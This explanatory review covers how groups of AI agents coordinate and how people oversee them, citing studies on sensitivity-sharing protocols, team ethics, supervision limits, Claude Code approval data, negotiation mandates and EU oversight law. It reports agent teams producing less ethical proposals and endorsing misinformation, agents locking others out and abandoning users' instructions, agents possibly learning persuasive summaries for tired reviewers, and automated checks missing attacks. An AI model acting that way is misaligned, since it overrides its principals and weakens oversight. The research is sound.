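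Large groups may also fail to agree at all. In a game that Thomson Reuters describes, each agent sees a small piece of a flag and the group has to name the country. Sixteen agents recognised the French flag, but 64 agents split into camps, with one insisting on France and another on Peru.

### Sharing how a decision would change

Agents that know only each other's decisions can also all react the same way. In *Levels of Agentic Coordination*, Chopra (2025) imagines two million agents that all try to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale. Each has a good plan, but together they crash the site and drive up the price.

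Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Ripple Effect Protocol*, propose that agents also share sensitivities, which are statements about how their decisions would change if conditions changed. Pandey is one of the co-authors. In a supply chain, an agent might order 120 units and add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%, or five fewer if its supplier's capacity improved. Each round has up to four steps:

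1. An agent receives its neighbours' decisions and sensitivities.
2. It makes its own decision and states its own sensitivity.
3. The protocol combines the neighbours' sensitivities and uses them to adjust the agent's coordination variables, such as a target level of stock, which guide its next decision. A formula does this for numbers and a language model does it for text.
4. If the whole group needs one answer, the protocol takes the median of the agents' values.

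The researchers compared this with agents that sent their decisions and reasons as ordinary messages. In the Beer Game, a simulation of a supply chain, each company sees only its own stock and its neighbour's orders, so a small change in demand can cause growing swings further up the chain. When customer demand doubled, the protocol reduced the total cost from $7,300 to $4,251. Orders settled within three or four rounds, compared with more than ten with ordinary messages. Sending sensitivities as numbers reduced the cost to $4,680, so most of the gain didn't depend on text.

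In Fishbanks, 12 fishing companies share a stock of fish that collapses if they catch too much. The protocol slowed the stock's decline but did not stop it. It improved a sustainability index by 25.2% and kept the index above the critical level for two more seasons.

In the third test, 20 agents had to agree on a time and price for a film. With the protocol, 70 to 75% of them reached agreement, even when 60% of the links between agents were missing. With ordinary messages, agreement never exceeded 35%. Chopra and colleagues also report that up to 200 agents could converge, though they give two different ranges for the number of rounds, 3 to 9 and 3 to 15.

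These differences are large, but the protocol changed two things at once. Agents sent if-then statements, and software turned those statements into shared targets. Agents might have done nearly as well by sending the same statements in ordinary messages, or by having a common target for stock. The tests also used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and ran only three to five trials for each set-up.

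The protocol assumes that agents are honest and cooperative. Taking a median limits the effect of one extreme value, but a company could still exaggerate its sensitivities to influence its neighbours' targets before that step. Another difficulty arises when agents reason alike. In Chopra's ticket example, an agent hears through friends of friends that other groups are moving from Friday to Tuesday, and suggests Tuesday. If every agent does the same, the rush moves to Tuesday. Agents need some way to divide themselves between the days, such as random choice or an allocation.

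### Good members and a worse team

A group of agents can make decisions that depart from standards each member follows when working alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and teams 12 tasks in which business goals conflict with ethics. They judged ethics mostly by the constitution Anthropic publishes for Claude, so "aligned" here means following the developer's own rules.

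Ten tasks asked a consultancy to write a business proposal and were based on cases where US agencies had penalised companies. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted more profit. Countrywide Financial had increased its profit through discriminatory lending, which led to a $355 million settlement. The other two tasks were to write software for a news recommender, which could get more views by promoting misinformation, and for a hospital's treatment system, which could save money by missing cases of sepsis.

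With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. In the consultancy, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of this gap came from refusals, which counted as perfectly ethical, but a gap of 2.27 points remained among proposals that answered the request. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing their source also found the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

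The transcripts suggest two explanations. The first is that managers split the task into parts, none of which included ethics. An agent that only had to search the web or project costs didn't consider who might be harmed, while a single agent with the whole problem always did. The second is that objections had no effect. Consultancy agents ignored colleagues who raised concerns, then stopped emailing them. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation, although it had itself written a more balanced algorithm. Adding simple reviews didn't close the gap, and the team's structure made little difference across 90 variations.

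A newer model helped in some settings. The table gives the team's score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Setting | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

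The business advantage nearly disappeared where the ethical gap nearly closed, so much of the Opus 4.1 teams' gain may have come from ignoring limits that single agents respected. In the news task, single agents and teams using Opus 4.5 became more careful by the same amount, so the gap remained. Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap about as large as Opus 4.1's, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini had no consistent gap. The results show that testing each agent separately isn't enough, but they don't show how common the problem is in ordinary work, because Shen and colleagues chose tasks that would bring out such conflicts.

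### Agents as representatives

Agents could also take part in collective decisions on behalf of people. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), Jarrett and colleagues define an agent as a good representative if the decision procedure still produces an equivalent outcome when the agent takes a person's place. They applied this definition to groups of people with different opinions who were looking for a statement they could all support, and concluded that fine-tuning a language model to stand in for individual members is feasible.

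This definition has the advantage that a representative doesn't have to reproduce a person's every word. But whether a representative passes the test depends on the procedure. In a vote among thousands, one representative could misread its principal completely and still pass, because the result wouldn't change. Replacing many people at once without changing the result is harder, because representatives that run on the same model may all misread their principals in the same direction.

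Even independent errors matter in a small group. In *Project Swap*, the book-trading experiment, agents ranked two books in the same order as their users 61% of the time. Suppose five people all prefer the same one of two books, and five agents with that accuracy vote on their behalf. If the agents' errors are independent, the group will choose the other book about 30% of the time.

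## How people set goals, intervene and stay responsible

An agent that represents a person can misread what that person wants, so people need ways to direct agents, correct them and check their work. Companies and regulators often describe all of this as keeping a "human in the loop". But these jobs need different information and amounts of time, and a system that supports one may not support the others.

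### Four roles for people

A person can set the goal and its limits, take part as a member of the team, approve particular steps, or review the work afterwards. The case of the patient who needs a specialist has room for all four:

| Role | Example | What the person needs from shared context | What the person needs from records of negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal and limits | The patient says an early date matters more than a low bill | The realistic options and their costs, before the agents start | Which limit prevented a deal, in case the patient wants to change it |
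| Take part | A nurse arranges transport with the patient's daughter | The current plan, and a notice when it changes | Which offers are still open, so that the nurse promises nothing an agent has given away |
| Approve a step | A doctor confirms a change of drug | The facts that matter for this step, and whether anyone can reverse it | What each side gives up, and what happens if the doctor refuses |
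| Review afterwards | A manager finds out why the tablets ran out | What each agent had in its context when it acted | Who offered and accepted what, and on whose authority |

Someone who sees only the step they are approving can't tell whether the goal still makes sense. A later reviewer can see everything that happened, but by then the tablets have run out.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an open-source system from Microsoft that gives one user the first three roles:

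1. A lead agent proposes a plan, in which each step names the agent that will do it. The user can edit the plan or ask for a new one, and nothing runs until the user accepts it. Later changes to the plan also need the user's approval.
2. During the work, the lead agent treats the user as another agent on the team. It can ask the user to clarify the task or to solve a puzzle that a website uses to keep out bots. The user can also take over the browser.
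3. Before each action, the software checks how the developer has labelled that type of action. Uploading a file always needs approval, and scrolling never does. A click may or may not be harmless, so a separate language model decides whether to ask the user.

MPAC, the protocol for agents with different principals, supports review by requiring every change, conflict report and decision to identify the principal responsible and the information behind it. A reviewer can then distinguish an agent that ignored a cancellation from one that never received it. But even a careful log may be incomplete, because agents have coordinated through channels nobody set up for them. People also can't read the messages of agents that exchange internal state.

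### How many agents one person can supervise

Research on robots provides a simple estimate. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use two quantities. The neglect time is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring it back to its best. One person can manage at most this many robots:

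neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each agent runs alone for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of a person's attention, one person can manage at most 27/3 + 1 = 10 agents. While one agent runs, the person has time to help the other nine.

This arrangement leaves the person no free time and works only if every agent asks for help on schedule. Suppose the times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with the same averages. Each agent then waits about six minutes for attention, twice as long as the conversation, and only about 7.5 of the ten agents are running on average, according to a standard queueing calculation. The person also needs time to remember what each agent is doing. If this takes a minute per visit, the limit falls to 27/4 + 1 = 7.75, or seven agents after rounding down.

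The result also depends on the standard of work. Crandall and colleagues note that a higher performance threshold means a shorter neglect time, so somebody who tolerates more mistakes can supervise more robots. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) adds that the formula combines how long a robot can actually work alone with how long the person thinks it can. In a study with human-robot teams, the two most common versions of the formula overestimated how many robots people could manage. If an agent can work alone for 27 minutes but a person checks it every nine because they don't trust it, they can manage only four agents. If they come back after an hour, the agent sits idle for 33 minutes.

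The formula assumes that the robots are independent, meaning that none can do another's job or affect its performance. Agents that work towards a joint goal rarely meet this condition. Suppose each conversation takes an extra minute for every other agent, because the person has to check how the answer affects that agent's work. With four agents, each conversation takes six minutes, so conversations with the other three take 18 of the 27 minutes available. With five, each takes seven minutes and conversations with the other four take 28, which is too long, so the limit falls from ten agents to four.

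Dependence can shorten the neglect time too. When one coding agent changes a function that another relies on, the second agent's work may become useless at once, even though that agent is still running and hasn't requested any input. *Assessing cooperation in human control of heterogeneous robots* (Wang, Wang and Lewis, 2008) extended the model to include the demands of coordinating dependent robots. In the extreme case, a person who steers two robots by hand to push the same box has no free time, because the box stops as soon as the person neglects both robots.

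### Developers with several coding agents

For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once. Most ran two to four, and eight usually ran three. All 14 found it an effort to coordinate and monitor the agents. They often discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer, and one developer couldn't remember what they had told an agent in another window. Eleven split the work so that agents wouldn't touch each other's output. One found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one at a time.

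The researchers then built a tool that maps dependencies between tasks, suggests an order, and shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers each worked on two small projects for up to 20 minutes, one with the tool and one without. Each project had six tasks, including two that changed the same file and two that had to be done in order.

| Average per developer | Without the tool | With the tool |
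|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks finished per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising | 2.56 | 4.00 |

The developers did not feel significantly more in control with the tool, or more successful at redirecting agents. They also didn't have to review or merge any code, which would have taken much of their attention in real work. The study therefore measures how many agents a person can keep busy, and the number whose work a person can check is probably lower. According to figures that Long and colleagues cite, coding agents write 34 to 47 tokens per second and adults read about five, so a person couldn't keep up with reading everything that even one agent writes.

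### What people approve and when they interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

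That interpretation is plausible, but the figures can't confirm it, because experienced users may take on harder tasks, which go wrong more often. People most often interrupted the agent to supply technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent stopped by itself to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of those stops and asked for approval for an action in only 11%.

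People were less involved in more complex tasks. On Anthropic's wider service for developers, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex. These are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes counted human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) tests whether approvals prevent harm. Users approved 97% of the agent's requests to carry out an action, which doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most of the actions were probably safe. In a more direct test, a research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent on a coding task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of them. The testers'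 rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Requiring human approval as well as the automated check would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone, because only six of the testers rejected a command that the check would have let through. But the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the artificial environment, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also sells the product and had decided to make the automated check its default.

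People pay more attention to some decisions than to others. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before it started work. This shows that users don't approve everything automatically, but it doesn't measure how well they detect danger, because many may have preferred a different approach.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing agents wears down the skills that oversight requires. Someone who mostly approves an agent's work gets less practice at doing it and loses track of the details. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial control as an irony of automation. Operators have to take over in the rare, difficult cases that their routine work no longer prepares them for. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train agents on people's approvals, the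 agents may learn to write confident summaries that tired reviewers easily approve. Their evidence comes mostly from earlier automation, studies of chatbots and developers' own accounts, so it's unclear how quickly skills decline when people oversee agents.

Their remedies include having agents finish a meaningful unit of work before asking for a review, and having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation. Others are breaks, rotation, regular practice without AI, and a rule that nobody approves work they would profit from. Organisations can also plant known errors to measure how many a reviewer catches, as the test with dangerous commands did. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data to judge employees.

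### People as members of the team

People can improve an agent's work, as well as make it safer, by taking part in it. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) provides a workspace where a person and an agent edit the same document or notebook without taking turns. Each can send messages at any time, and the software notifies the agent when the shared work changes. Each also has private areas, such as a search window.

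With real users, the best collaborative agents beat fully autonomous ones in 86% of comparisons on travel planning, 74% on data analysis and 66% on writing a review of related research. People had information the agents lacked, such as their own travel preferences. But the agents communicated badly in 65% of cases and failed to keep track of the situation in 40%.

Collaboration also made some results worse. In tests where a language model played the user, a basic collaborative agent running GPT-4o delivered a travel plan within the step limit 74.5% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the autonomous version. The plans it delivered scored higher, at 0.641 out of 1 compared with 0.591, but on data analysis it scored lower than the autonomous version, at 0.311 compared with 0.408. These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably collaborate better. The results still suggest that developers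 should involve a person where that person has something to contribute, such as a preference or specialist knowledge.

### What an agent may concede

An agent that negotiates needs a mandate, a statement of what it may agree to on its principal's behalf. Suppose an agent is bargaining for a research group's share of a hospital's computer cluster. The group wants 50 hours next week, needs at least 40, and is using them to analyse patient data for a grant report. A sensible mandate might divide the possible concessions like this:

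| Concession | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accept 45 hours | The agent | The amount is within the range the group set |
| Run the jobs at night | The agent | This changes the method but not the result |
| Give up ten of the 40 hours it needs for a promise of 30 next month | The group | The deal breaks the limit and relies on somebody else's promise |
| Let the other group use the patient data | The hospital, under its privacy rules | The group can't give away other people's rights |
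| Abandon the analysis | The group | The goal belongs to the group |

An agent can usually make a concession without asking if its principal has set the limits, a mistake would do little harm and nobody outside the deal loses a right. It should ask first when a concession changes the goal, creates a lasting obligation or can't be reversed. The mandate also needs an expiry date and the name of a person who can change it. Agents need these limits because they aren't good enough at guessing what users want, as the book-trading experiment showed.

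An agent with a narrow mandate has to stop and ask its principal more often, which takes time, but the limits can help it in a negotiation. Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a negotiator with no authority to give way can refuse more convincingly than one who could give way but prefers not to. The other side still shouldn't learn what the limits are, so agents need a record of the offers that both sides can see and a separate record of the mandate that only the principal and an authorised reviewer can read.

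### When principals disagree about the goal

Suppose two clinics share an agent that allocates time on a scanner. One clinic wants the shortest waits, and the other wants to treat the most urgent patients first, even if average waits grow. More evidence won't settle the disagreement, because the clinics want different things. If the agent averages the two goals without telling anyone, it pursues a policy that neither clinic chose.

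According to Qian and colleagues, independent principals can settle such a conflict by agreeing between themselves, following a policy they adopted in advance, or referring it to an arbiter they both accept. The agents should then present the choice clearly to the people. They can state the two positions, what each would mean for patients, when somebody has to decide and what will happen if nobody does. Meanwhile, they can continue work that both goals require, such as confirming which patients still need a scan.

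In MPAC, principals also choose beforehand whether human authority takes effect before or after agents make a change. Agents can either make the change and report it afterwards or wait until the coordinator authorises it. Qian et al. consider reporting afterwards suitable for colleagues who trust each other and recommend prior authorisation between organisations. If agents report changes afterwards, a principal who objects may have to undo work that others already rely on.

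Anthropic's experiment with conflicting migrations is a useful test of these rules. Some agents settled a dispute with a speed contest, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The losing agents kept their agreement with the other agents but exceeded their mandates, because nothing in their instructions let them decide the programming language by contest.

An agent can, however, reasonably agree to a truce without asking its user, because a truce stops the damage, has few downsides and leaves each user free to insist on the original instruction. The agents could even have run the contest if they had left the original server in place and given their users the results as evidence. If the users had agreed in advance that the fastest version would win, the losing agents could have accepted defeat.

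An agent can't compensate a user whose instructions it abandons, so people have to take responsibility. The users are responsible for their instructions, but none could have known that the other two had given conflicting ones. Whoever gave three agents control of one server was in the best position to prevent the dispute by naming a person to decide between conflicting instructions.

### More autonomy or more checkpoints

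Supporters of more autonomy have strong evidence that approving every action doesn't work. The testers let most of the dangerous commands through, and their approval added almost nothing to the automated check. Long sessions and parallel agents make the problem worse. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that with automatic checks, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as under the old default. People who don't have to approve hundreds of harmless commands have more time for plans, results and unusual events. Anthropic therefore argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action. In its view, what matters is whether people can monitor the work effectively and intervene.

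Supporters of more checkpoints can accept all this and still reply that the ability to intervene may be of very little use. Agents act quickly, and in the migration experiment some had locked the others out before they began to negotiate. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, a group of agents that takes 10,000 actions a day also takes about 80 irreversible ones. Most evidence for autonomy comes from software, where people can test the result and restore an earlier version, but a clinic can't undo a dose the patient has already taken. Mitchell and colleagues also reject the idea that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns documents for a person to assess, while a person using an agent has to authorise actions in the middle of a plan.

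The automated check isn't perfect either. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant approvals don't keep people safe, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the check. He would like more independent tests, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. In separate tests by the safety company Apollo Research, the check missed 12% of deliberately designed attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

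The evidence supports using fewer but better checkpoints. Reducing the number of requests isn't enough, because even early in a session the testers rejected only about 17% of dangerous commands. A person should approve the plan, any change to the goal, commitments to other parties and serious, irreversible actions. Each request should explain the consequences and give the person a real alternative. Automated checks and restricted permissions can handle the rest, with people reviewing a sample afterwards. Work that is hard to test, such as medical advice, should have more of these checkpoints.

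### Legal duties

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that AI agents already act too quickly and too often for the people legally responsible to control them, and that the problem is worst when one or a few people answer for many agents. Using other AI agents as monitors helps only partly, because the monitors have the same weaknesses and can detect a problem without being able to prevent it. A signed approval is weak evidence of control if the signer had no time to read it.

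Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that decide which emergency patients to treat first, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to their tendency to trust it too much, and override the output or stop the system. Oversight measures must fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so the Article doesn't require a person to approve every action.

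The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under amendments that EU negotiators agreed in 2026, it applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The requirement applies to each system separately. If a clinic's agent and an insurer's agent together delay a patient's treatment, each company may have overseen its own agent properly while nobody watched how the two worked together.

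On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office published a call by Andy Burnham for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement that includes human oversight. The call is a diplomatic proposal and places no new legal duty on companies.
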